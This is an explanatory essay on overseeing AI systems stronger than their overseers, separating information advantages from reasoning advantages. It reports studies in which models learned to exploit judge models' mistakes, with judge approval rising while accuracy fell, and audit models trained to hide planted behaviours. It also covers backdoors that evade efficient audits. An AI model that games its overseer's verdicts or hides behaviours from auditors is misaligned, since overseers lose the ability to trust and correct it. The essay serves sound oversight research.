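# Information advantage and reasoning advantage in the oversight of stronger AI

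## Overseeing an AI that outperforms its overseer

AI companies rely on people, and increasingly on other AI systems, to judge the output of the systems they build. The person or weaker model doing the judging is called the overseer. Oversight becomes difficult when the AI is better at a task than its overseer, which can happen for two different reasons. An example from software illustrates the difference.

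An online shop sometimes charges a customer twice because its app resends the payment request when the connection is slow. An AI submits a fix that makes the payment server ignore any request that repeats an order number within ten seconds. The reviewer reads the code, finds that it does this, and approves it. But the reviewer has not seen the server log, where the repeated requests arrive thirty seconds after the originals, so the fix will catch none of them. The reviewer could have discovered this by checking the log, but not by reading the code more carefully. A careful reviewer might still have asked where the ten seconds came from.

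Now suppose the reviewer has the log from the start, and the AI submits a different fix, in which the server checks for an existing payment on the order and charges the customer only if it finds none. The shop runs two servers, and the log shows that a repeated request sometimes reaches one server a few thousandths of a second after the original reaches the other. The reviewer studies the log and the code and sees nothing wrong. Yet both servers can do the check before either has recorded a payment, in which case both charge the customer. The reviewer has all the information needed to find this fault but lacks the analysis. Someone could help by writing out the order of events on the two servers and pointing to the moment when both checks find no payment.

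An AI has an information advantage when it has evidence or learned facts that its overseer lacks. For example, it might discover a double charge by reading a log that the overseer never saw. It has a reasoning advantage when it reaches better conclusions from the same evidence, such as working out the double charge from a log and code that the overseer also had.

### How a verdict becomes a training signal

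An AI might submit a fix that it could recognise as faulty, because developers use overseers' verdicts to train it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reinforce behaviour that human evaluators rate highly and penalise behaviour they rate poorly (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*). People are too slow to rate every output, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs. The reward model learns from the user's feedback what the user wants, and developers then use its scores to train the AI (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*).

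Developers can also let an AI judge supply the reward directly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ask a judge model for eight separate verdicts on each piece of work and use the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six favourable votes earn 0.75. The training algorithm then makes the AI more likely to produce highly rewarded outputs and less likely to produce poorly rewarded ones.

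The reward depends only on the reviewer's verdict, so when the reviewer approves the ten-second fix, the AI earns the same reward as it would for a fix that works. Over thousands of reviews, the AI learns that a fault goes unpenalized if it is visible only in an unopened log or, as with the two servers, if it is subtle enough. Reviewers who wrongly reject sound fixes also teach the AI to avoid good work that looks bad.

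Occasional random mistakes do limited damage because they tend to cancel out over many verdicts, but systematic mistakes accumulate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI safety research is full of "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so errors pass undetected. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the consequence for question answering. If the people giving feedback cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

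The effect appears even in school arithmetic. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on word problems, using as the reward the verdicts of a judge model that saw the problem and the proposed solution but no answer key. In one problem, about how many pictures three children drew, the model in training correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model almost five times its size, accepted the solution. With a weaker judge, the same size as the model in training, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 78% to 99% over 150 training steps, while the share that was correct fell from 61% to 43%. When Wang used the same recipe on the same model but rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose by about five percentage points, which indicates that the earlier drop came from the judge's verdicts rather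 than the rest of the recipe.

Wang's judges had every fact they needed, and most were larger than the models they judged, so an overseer does not have to be weaker than the AI for training to exploit its mistakes. Researchers disagree about how much a weaker overseer worsens the problem. Kenton and colleagues hold that the exploitation gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the AI in training. Wang found signs that the judge's own skill matters more than its lead over the trainee. A judge six times the size of its trainee was fooled by wrong answers 3.5 times sooner than a bigger judge only five times the size of its trainee. But the study covered twelve pairings, too few to separate the two explanations, and the judge was the smaller model in only one of them, so the study provides little evidence about overseers much weaker than the AI they oversee.

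Developers can avoid fallible verdicts on some tasks by rewarding an AI for matching a reference answer or passing automatic tests. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that a reference answer can be an incomplete target, that rewards from a model can reinforce the mistakes of the AI being trained, and that an AI can exploit whatever a set of tests leaves out. For example, the two-server fix would pass a test that sends payment requests one at a time.

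### Scalable oversight and four methods

Scalable oversight refers to attempts to keep supervision reliable as an AI surpasses its overseers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to give models reliable labels, rewards or critiques in a way that keeps working after the models reach broadly human-level performance. Burns and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People then have to decide whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, and whether the AI answers questions about it honestly.

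Four methods come up again and again in this work, and they intervene at different places.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two opposing AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements. The overseer acts as judge and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. Each AI is trained to win, and the method relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

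In recursive reward modeling, developers first train an AI on work that people can evaluate unaided. They then use it to help people evaluate the next, more capable AI, and repeat the process. Leike and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a novel. Other AIs summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the development of the characters to help the user judge the book.

In weak-to-strong generalization, Burns and colleagues train a strong model on labels from a weaker model, which acts as the overseer, without correcting its mistakes. They hope the strong model's existing knowledge of the task will let it outperform the weaker one.

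Auditing games examine a whole model rather than single answers. One team plants a hidden flaw or behaviour in a model, and another team tries to find it. Evan Hubinger proposed this exercise as a research project in *Automating Auditing*. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a standing collection of 56 models for such games. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was further trained not to admit to it.

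### How researchers test the methods

These methods are for tasks on which nobody can check the AI's answer, so it is hard to tell whether they work. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, one of the researchers behind the debate experiments, describes the difficulty as wanting to do better on things where we do not even know what doing better means.

The usual way around this problem is to "sandwich" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable, as Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The less capable group has to get work out of the model that is as good as what the experts would have got. In one of Cotra's examples, which is close to the payment fix, expert engineers first train a model to write short programs, and then people who cannot code try to match that performance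 with a process of their own. In another, people oversee a model that translates between two languages, only one of which they speak fluently.

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental procedure. The non-experts work with the model, without any help from the experts or anything the experts have written, until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts assess the result only at the end. If the non-experts were wrong to be convinced, the researchers revise the method and start again. The aim is a method that non-experts can get right at the first attempt, because no expert will be able to assess the result when an AI surpasses them all.

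Bowman and colleagues also introduced a shortcut that most later studies have used. They replaced the experts with a set of questions whose answers were already known, and scored the non-experts against those answers. This loses some precision, since without experts it is harder to say how good the best possible result would have been. Researchers must also check that the participants don't already know the answers, because they can learn nothing about oversight from those who do. In each of the two tasks, one of the five participants did far better alone than the other four, and better than the model's best result, so Bowman and colleagues excluded these two people.

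A second substitution replaces the non-experts with a weaker AI. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) to save money and run more experiments. Kenton and colleagues give a further reason in the 2026 work on debate training. Developers may well use the previous generation of a model to oversee the training of the next, and a smaller judge mimics that situation. They chose mathematics problems with reference answers, which they kept out of the debate training and used only to measure its effects. The planted behaviours in *AuditBench* serve a similar purpose, since the researchers know what the auditor should find.

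A weak model is a convenient stand-in for a human overseer, but it may not be a representative one. Burns and colleagues warn that weak models may make different kinds of mistakes from those people will make with superhuman systems. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with both human and model overseers and got different results. Evidence from model judges is therefore an unreliable guide to how people would perform, and vice versa.

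A judge's score against known answers means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is direct answering, in which the judge answers without help from the stronger AI, showing how much the judge already knew. If a judge picks the right answer 80% of the time after a debate, only the improvement over the judge's unaided score can be credited to the debate. Carro and colleagues measure this improvement by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate. Where the AIs have a text that the judge lacks, Kenton and colleagues also test the judge with the full text, which shows how well the judge does with the same information as the AIs.

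The other common baseline is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single AI or human expert argues for one answer, and the judge can ask questions before deciding. The experimenters assign the answer, which is wrong half the time. They allow the consultant twice as much text per turn as a debater, so that the judge reads the same amount of argument in both conditions. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which the overseer cannot check what an unreliable expert says and there is no opponent to object.

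Debate may beat consultancy more easily than it beats direct answering, in which the judge answers alone. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. For example, if a judge scored 70% alone, 60% after hearing a consultant and 67% after a debate, debate would beat consultancy but still make the judge less accurate. Any claim that debate works should therefore include the baseline it was compared with.

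Experimenters also need to state how they put the overseer at a disadvantage, and their methods vary a good deal. Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a short story that the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues ran some tasks of that kind, and others in which judge and debaters saw the same material and differed only in ability. Carro and colleagues chose debaters that outscored the judges on general benchmarks, because such a gap covers many abilities at once. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) goes furthest in this direction. Its formal model gives each participant a single number for capability, and participants with higher numbers answer more accurately.

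On such a scale, the reviewer without the log and the reviewer who cannot follow the two servers could have the same score, even though the log would help only the first. A measure of the capability gap between an AI and its overseer, however exact, doesn't show whether the overseer lacks information or reasoning ability. For debate, recursive reward modeling, weak-to-strong generalization and auditing games, the question is whether the method addresses the AI's better information or its better reasoning.

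## Defining and measuring the two advantages

An experimenter can separate the two advantages by changing either the evidence or the reasoner and keeping the other fixed. If the same reasoner does better after receiving the AI's extra evidence, the improvement measures the information advantage. If the AI does better than the overseer when both have the same evidence, the difference measures the reasoning advantage.

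A reasoner here is the person, model or team that draws the conclusion. Evidence includes anything the reasoner can consult and, in principle, facts learned long before the task, though a log file is much easier to share than expertise built up over a career.

### Splitting the gap

Let the accuracy A(r, i) be the share of questions that reasoner r answers correctly when given information i. Suppose each question is whether a proposed software fix works, and the extra information is a file of server logs. Testing each of two reasoners with and without the file gives four accuracies. The table uses invented numbers.

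| | Without the file | With the file |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reasoner (the overseer) | 55% | 75% |
| Strong reasoner (the AI) | 60% | 95% |

The AI has the file and the overseer does not, so the capability gap is 95 − 55 = 40 percentage points. Getting from 55 to 95 takes two steps, adding the file and replacing the overseer with the AI, which can come in either order.

Suppose the overseer gets the file first. Accuracy rises from 55% to 75%, which is 20 points for information. Replacing the overseer with the strong reasoner, who also has the file, then adds 20 points for reasoning:

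A(strong, file) − A(weak, no file) = [A(weak, file) − A(weak, no file)] + [A(strong, file) − A(weak, file)]

40 = 20 + 20

Now suppose the change of reasoner comes first. Without the file, the strong reasoner scores only 60%, so reasoning contributes 5 points. Adding the file then raises accuracy from 60% to 95%, which is 35 points for information:

A(strong, file) − A(weak, no file) = [A(strong, no file) − A(weak, no file)] + [A(strong, file) − A(strong, no file)]

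40 = 5 + 35

Information makes up half of the gap in one calculation and seven eighths of it in the other, although both use the same four accuracies. The results differ because the file adds 20 points to the weak reasoner's accuracy and 35 to the strong one's. Statisticians call the extra 15 points an interaction. The gap consists of 20 points from the file alone, 5 from better reasoning alone, and 15 that appear only when the strong reasoner has the file. For example, a log with exact times and the ability to follow the order of events on two servers are each of little use without the other.

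The share of the gap due to information therefore has no single value unless the interaction is zero. Dividing the 15 points equally gives 27.5 points for information and 12.5 for reasoning, but the data give no reason to prefer an equal division. Economists have the same problem when they split a wage gap between two groups into a part due to differences in schooling and experience and a part due to differences in how employers reward them. Some economists report the interaction separately.

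The interaction can also be negative, when good reasoning makes up for missing evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the file raises the overseer from 55% to 90% and the AI from 85% to 95%. This could happen if the file stated the cause of the fault and the AI could usually work it out anyway. The gap is still 40 points, but giving the overseer the file would now close 35 of them instead of 20. A single score for each party would not show this difference, because the overseer scores 55% without the file and the AI scores 95% with it in both cases.

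For someone trying to improve oversight, the separate comparisons are more useful than a percentage split. In the table, giving the overseer the file adds 20 points, while improving its reasoning without the file adds 5, so a team that can make only one of these changes would gain more by providing the file. Few experiments measure all four accuracies. Kenton and colleagues measure both accuracies in the overseer's row on some tasks by testing the same judge with and without an article. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares ways of helping a judge that already sees the whole task.

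### Two practical tests

When nobody has measured all four accuracies, two simpler checks can often show which advantage is at work. The first is whether the gap closes when the overseer gets everything the AI saw. The second is whether it closes when the overseer gets unlimited time with the material already at hand.

Showing the reviewer the server log would remove the AI's advantage on the ten-second payment fix, but giving them more time with the code would not. On the two-server fix, only more time can help, because the reviewer could write out every order in which the servers might act and eventually find the one that charges the customer twice.

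*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an even simpler contrast. Someone knows exactly what program a computer runs but is unsure what it will output. The output may depend on a coin toss the person did not see, and thinking will not reveal how the coin landed. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, which the person can calculate without observing anything new.

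Both tests are easy to run badly. If the reviewer spends the extra time asking a colleague for the log, the time test ends up measuring the effect of information. A reviewer who receives ten million lines of log an hour before the deadline can't read most of them, so a gap that remains may reflect a lack of time.

Experimenters can't give an overseer unlimited time, but they can keep doubling the time and check whether accuracy levels off. If it levels off below the AI's accuracy, the overseer may lack evidence, or may lack an ability that more time does not provide. For example, a small model may repeat the same mistake however long it runs, and a person who has never heard of two servers interfering with each other may never think to check for it.

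The interaction also affects these tests. With the numbers in the table, the file alone brings the overseer to 75%. If unlimited time would let the overseer reason as well as the AI, time alone would bring the overseer only to 60%. Each test would therefore leave much of the gap open, but time and the file together would close it. Anyone who runs the tests separately should also run them together before concluding that something else is missing.

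### Reasoners who know every consequence

The standard theories of knowledge and rational belief cannot represent a reasoning advantage, because they describe reasoners who have already drawn every conclusion that their evidence supports.

In standard epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, a person knows a statement if it is true in every possible world that fits the person's information. Suppose the reviewer knows the code and the log, and it follows from them that the two-server fix will charge some customers twice. The fix is then faulty in every world that fits the reviewer's information, so by this definition the reviewer already knows it is faulty.

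Philosophers call this problem logical omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* defines it as the property that anyone who knows a set of statements also knows everything that follows logically from them. That includes every theorem of the logic, since theorems follow from any statements. Two reasoners with the same information have the same possible worlds and so know the same things. A(r, i) would then depend only on i, and the reasoning advantage would always be zero.

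The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who set out the approach in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, recognized from the beginning that "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q", particularly when the statements are complicated. His first answer was to keep the logic but describe denying an unnoticed consequence of what one knows as "indefensible" rather than inconsistent. Critics objected that this treats the problem as a fault in the statement, when the real problem is the person's limited ability to reason.

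Later logicians changed the theory. In awareness logic, a person knows something explicitly only if it follows from their information and they are also aware of it. The reviewer then knows about the double charge only implicitly, while the AI knows about it explicitly. Hintikka later proposed "impossible possible worlds", which a limited reasoner treats as possible because they have not noticed the contradictions in them. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) compares these approaches with two others, one of which credits a reasoner only with what its own algorithm can work out. It shows that the four can describe the same states of knowledge in some settings but not in others, especially when probabilities are involved.

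Replacing knowledge with degrees of belief does not solve the problem. An ideal Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every statement and updates it on new evidence. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated the digit.

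Two ideal Bayesians with the same starting beliefs and the same evidence must agree about everything. If their starting beliefs differ, they can disagree, and one may turn out to be more accurate. But each reasons perfectly from its own assumptions, so neither can point out a step the other has missed.

### Ranking evidence for ideal reasoners

If every reasoner is ideal, we only need to compare their evidence. The statistician David Blackwell developed the standard way to do this. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) treats any source of evidence as an "experiment", which assigns probabilities to the possible observations in each state of the world. Experiment α is more informative than experiment β if, for every decision problem, a person using α can achieve any expected losses achievable with β. Blackwell took this definition from earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman.

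Suppose two hypothetical tests check whether a software fix works. For sound and faulty fixes alike, the more accurate test is right 90% of the time and the less accurate one 80% of the time. Someone with the more accurate test could reverse its result at random one time in eight. The altered result would be right 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 80% of the time, the same as the less accurate test. Someone with the more accurate test can therefore do anything that someone with the less accurate one can, whatever the decision and however serious a mistake would be.

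Blackwell proved in 1951 that α is more informative than β whenever adding random noise to α can reproduce β in this way. The converse, that a more informative experiment can always reproduce a less informative one, was harder to prove, and Blackwell's 1951 proof of it covered only two possible states of the world. Sherman and Stein extended the result for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

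In Blackwell's ordering, an AI has more information than its overseer exactly when anyone with the AI's evidence could reproduce the overseer's. For example, an AI that has read the code and the log has more information than a reviewer who has read only the code. But the ordering leaves many cases unranked. If the AI has read the log while the reviewer has interviewed the customers, each may be better placed to make some decisions, and neither has more information overall.

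Blackwell's ordering also applies only to people who can make full use of their information. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states it for "every Bayesian decision maker". With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover a readable log from a copy encrypted with a known public key. The ordering therefore ranks the two as equally informative, although a real reviewer could use only the readable log.

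### Information that a limited reasoner can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from this problem. They define information relative to an observer who can use only certain methods of prediction, and they call the set of those methods V. Let Y be what the observer wants to predict, such as whether a fix works, and let X be the evidence. Then:

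H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(y | x) that any method f in V can achieve

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f(y | x) is the probability that the method assigns to the actual outcome y, given the evidence x. The penalty, −log₂ f(y | x), is measured in bits. It is 0 when this probability is 100% and 1 when it is 50%, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty without the evidence. Usable information, I_V(X → Y), is therefore how much the evidence improves the best predictions the observer can make.

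If V contains every possible method, the definition gives the same result as Claude Shannon's standard measure of information. With a more realistic V, the two can differ greatly. An encrypted message has high Shannon information about its contents but almost no usable information for an ordinary reader. Decrypting it increases the usable information, whereas in Shannon's theory, processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about something else. *Data Checklist* (2024) reconciles the two by noting that processing makes existing information easier to use but does not create any.

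The same thing happens when someone writes out the order of events on the two servers for the reviewer. This adds no new evidence, but it gives the reviewer more usable information. A certificate, such as a proof that a weak checker can follow, has a similar effect.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the definition, which measures the information that evidence adds to what the observer already has. We can apply it to the invented numbers in the table if we assume that each reasoner is always as confident as it is accurate, so that the overseer without the file, for example, always gives its answer a probability of 55%. The file then reduces the overseer's average penalty from 0.99 to 0.81 bits, so it gives the overseer 0.18 bits of usable information. It reduces the AI's penalty from 0.97 to 0.29 bits, so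 it gives the AI 0.68 bits, almost four times as much.

Under Blackwell's and Shannon's measures, the file's value does not depend on who reads it. Usable information is defined relative to a reader, so it can measure in bits how much more one reasoner gets from the same evidence than another. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out a version for single cases, which can be negative, for example when a log misleads the overseer about one particular fix. The average cannot be negative, because Xu and colleagues assume that the observer can always ignore the evidence. Real overseers sometimes fail to ignore a distraction, so more evidence may make their judgments worse.

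The main practical difficulty is specifying V. If the overseer is a model, researchers can let V be all the versions of the model that further training could produce, and estimate the usable information from data. But nobody can list all the methods of prediction available to a human overseer, so the table of accuracies and the two tests are more practical for humans.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea by dividing data into patterns that a limited observer can learn and a remainder that looks random to that observer. One of its examples is AlphaZero, a program given only the rules of a board game and a learning algorithm, which reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Human opponents also know the rules, and in principle anyone could have computed the practice games from them. AlphaZero's lead therefore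 came from computation, not from observing something its opponents could not. It is less clear how to classify the patterns it had learned by the end of training.

Usable information measures how well a limited reasoner can predict. It does not cover what such a reasoner should believe about a question it is still working out. This is the problem of logical uncertainty, and Garrabrant and colleagues propose a partial solution called logical induction. They imagine a market in which a share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the share prices, which change from day to day. The reasoner satisfies their criterion if no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy, and can lose only a limited amount, could make unlimited profits from those prices.

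Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this criterion. If the late digits of pi are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular late digit is a 7, and it moves to certainty once it can establish the digit. Similarly, a reviewer who has the code and the log can reasonably be 50% confident in the two-server fix and then change that figure after an hour's thought without new evidence, which an ideal Bayesian would never do. The algorithm is impractical, though. Garrabrant and colleagues note that it uses computing resources inefficiently, does not select which questions to work on, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run. Logical induction helps to explain what a reasoning advantage is but does not provide a way to measure one.

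### What only the overseer knows

So far the AI has had all the extra evidence, but overseers can have private information too, especially about what they want. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a situation in which both sides have private information. For example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf with a fast grasp. Its sensors, which the human operator cannot read, show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that the grasp will probably topple the stack. The robot has no direct access to the operator's priorities, such as how much a dropped load matters compared with a faster pick.

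In Tong's example, the grasp is worth an average of +430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. The operator therefore lets the robot go ahead, and would intervene only if the chance of a hazard were above about 34%. The robot can ask for oversight, with a penalty of 100, but an operator who does not treat the request as a sign of danger will approve the grasp anyway. So the robot does not ask, and the stack probably falls.

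The outcome changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. A request then raises the operator's estimate from 30% to 100%, and the operator stops the grasp. The robot is only 50% sure that the operator would want to stop it, but asking is still worthwhile because it loses 100 and avoids an expected loss of 0.5 × 840 = 420. The operator doesn't need the sensor readings, because one believable signal is enough to remove the harmful effect of the robot's information advantage.

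That solution relies on the robot and the operator receiving the same reward, as they do in Tong's game, so the robot gains nothing by sending a false signal. This condition may not hold elsewhere, since an AI rewarded for its overseer's approval might gain a great deal by sending one.

The operator's private information also complicates the measure of accuracy. A(r, i) requires a correct answer, and whether the fast grasp is correct depends partly on the operator's priorities. The operator has evidence about those priorities that the robot lacks, so the evidence test should also cover whether the AI would choose better if it knew everything the overseer knows about the overseer's own wishes.

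Tong applies the same model to a non-technical chief executive who supervises a coding agent. The agent inspects the company's software and discovers that a proposed change will expose a timing fault and cause some logins to fail. Tong treats this discovery as the agent's private information. But the chief executive could have all the code and still not find the fault, in which case much of the agent's lead would be a reasoning advantage by the definitions used here. Tong's model does not separate the two advantages, because it specifies that the human cannot observe the fault but not whether the human lacks the code or the ability to analyse it.

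## Cases that are hard to classify

Tong's coding example is hard to classify only because it leaves out a detail. In other cases, the simplest of which uses only arithmetic, we can know every detail and still be unsure which of the two advantages applies.

### Factoring and a private coin toss

An AI and its overseer are both shown the number 8051, and the AI says that it is 83 times 97. The overseer could have found 83 on the twenty-third attempt by dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2. The AI therefore has a reasoning advantage, because the number alone determines its factors and the overseer needed only more time to find them.

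The AI worked out the factors 83 and 97 from evidence that the overseer also had. The overseer didn't know them because it had not done the same work. The AI's message still counts as information in the ordinary sense, since it tells the overseer something new and lets it answer a question that was too hard before. By the measure of usable information, the message contains a good deal.

The message that 8051 is 83 times 97 replaces up to twenty-three divisions with one multiplication. It is a certificate, meaning a message that lets a weak checker confirm an answer it could not have found. Quanta Magazine illustrates the idea with sudoku. Solving a hard puzzle can take an hour, but anyone can check a completed grid by looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. The checker doesn't have to trust whoever filled in the grid, just as the multiplication confirms the factors no matter who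 supplied them or how that person found them.

Suppose the AI tosses a coin where the overseer cannot see it and reports heads. The overseer has nothing to compare the report with, and a detailed account of the toss would not help, because the AI could have written the same account after tails. The overseer needs either new evidence, such as a recording from a trusted camera, or a reason to believe the AI. The AI has a pure information advantage, which it cannot remove with a certificate that the overseer checks by reasoning alone.

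Computer scientists study the gap between finding and checking as the P versus NP problem. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP contains those for which a computer can efficiently check a certificate for a yes answer. Nobody has proved that the two differ. If they were the same, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). An overseer could then find certificates for NP problems without the AI's help.

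Many claims have no short proof that is easy to check. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but proving that a puzzle has none may require writing out an entire failed search. Nobody knows a general way to shorten that proof for very large grids. Debate is one proposal for checking claims of this kind.

### Secret primes

Someone chooses two secret primes of more than 300 digits each and publishes their product. No practical way to recover such primes from their product is known, and RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on this. A year later the same person announces the factors, and anyone can confirm them with one multiplication.

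The person who made the announcement only remembered a fact about the number's history, though to an onlooker the announcement looks like the work of a brilliant mathematician. This is an information advantage, because anyone who saw the original notes could have made the same announcement.

This case is hard to classify because unlimited time would also close the gap, since the onlooker could try every possible factor until they found the primes. Under Blackwell's ordering, which assumes ideal reasoners, the notes therefore have no value and the person who built the number has no information advantage, just as an encrypted log ranks equal to a readable one.

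But real overseers are not ideal reasoners. The builder and the onlooker would both succeed with the notes and almost certainly fail without them. Changing the evidence therefore accounts for the whole gap, whether we change it before or after changing the reasoner.

An overseer who cannot see the notes can still find out which advantage someone has by asking them to factor a different number, built by a third party. Only someone with a real factoring method will succeed, since remembering the first number's factors will not help. Tests of AI systems need the same precaution, because a model that saw a test's answers during training can look as if it worked them out. A certificate establishes that an answer is right, which is enough to approve that answer. But it does not show how the AI arrived at the answer, so it is not enough to predict how the AI will do on the next question.

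### A backdoor in a network anyone can inspect

Suppose a bank pays a contractor to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The contractor hands over the model with all its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model may still contain a backdoor, a mechanism that lets the contractor change the decision on any application by slightly altering the application in a secret way.

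*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proves two theorems about such backdoors. In the black-box theorem, an auditor can run the model but cannot look inside it. A malicious trainer can make a backdoored version of any machine learning model, and no efficient auditor can find even one input on which the two versions differ. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning codes that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

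In the white-box theorem, the auditor sees everything about the finished model, including its architecture, weights and training data, but no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing. This theorem covers a narrower class of models, which learn over "random features", meaning that the trainer draws part of the model at random and fits only the rest to the data. It also assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve continuous learning with errors, a problem that involves finding a hidden pattern in noisy numbers. The malicious trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

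The contractor has an information advantage over the auditor, as with the secret primes. The advantage comes from having the key, not from analysing the weights more cleverly. With the key, the auditor could alter a few applications and watch the decisions change.

The contractor's advantage over the auditor is partly one of reasoning and partly one of information. The weights determine what the model does on every possible input, and the theorem rules out only efficient tests, so an auditor with unlimited computing power might still find the backdoor. The advantage therefore lasts only as long as the auditor's reasoning is limited. But the auditor, despite having every weight and every training example, also lacks a record of where the random numbers came from. If the auditor had supplied those numbers and checked that the contractor used them, this kind of tampering would have been impossible,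 even with no improvement in the auditor's ability to read weights.

A contractor can also use the key to prove that a backdoor exists, but not to prove that there is none. An honest contractor has no key to hand over, and to the auditor this looks the same as a dishonest contractor keeping quiet.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe their findings as "decisive negative results" for current ways of holding outside trainers to account. The theorems show that some backdoors, though not necessarily all, can escape every efficient test, and the white-box theorem does not cover large language models. The theorems also concern a trainer's information about a model, not a model's information about its own aims.

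### Learned expertise

We can identify the missing fact in the primes and backdoor examples, but an expert's advantage is harder to identify because it has built up over years of both reading and practice.

One well-known attempt to measure it is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Highly skilled people from outside the relevant field scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect.

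The gap in knowledge is larger than the gap in raw scores. If people either know an answer or guess at random, a score of 34% means knowing about 12% of the answers, and 65% means knowing about 53%.

This expertise seems to be both a store of facts and a skill. For example, a question might ask how many signals a molecule will produce in a proton NMR spectrum, a standard chemical measurement. A non-expert can look up the rule that equivalent hydrogen atoms share a signal, but seeing which atoms in a complicated molecule are equivalent takes practice. If expertise were only a stock of published facts, half an hour on the web should have brought the non-experts much closer to the experts.

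This argument is weakest in assuming that web access gave the non-experts the facts. People may fail to find a fact online if they do not know what it is called or that it matters, and half an hour is not long enough to learn a field. Some of the gap that looks like skill may therefore be missing knowledge. Researchers could separate the two by giving non-experts a list of the facts each question depends on, without the steps that connect them. Any improvement would show how much of the gap came from missing facts. The remaining gap would be closer to pure skill, though some of that skill may be intuition that an expert cannot break into steps.

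GPQA's most popular subset, GPQA Diamond, is a poor choice for this purpose. It keeps only the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection exaggerates the gap between experts and non-experts.

### Ten thousand unread pages

An accountant receives 10,000 pages of company records, along with an AI's conclusion that they contain no sign of fraud, and must give a verdict by tomorrow. The accountant could easily follow any page, but reading them all at two minutes a page and eight hours a day would take about 42 days.

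The accountant and the AI have the same pages, and the accountant would need only more time to match the AI, so this is a reasoning advantage. The AI can do more reasoning before the deadline, even if it is no cleverer than the accountant on any single page.

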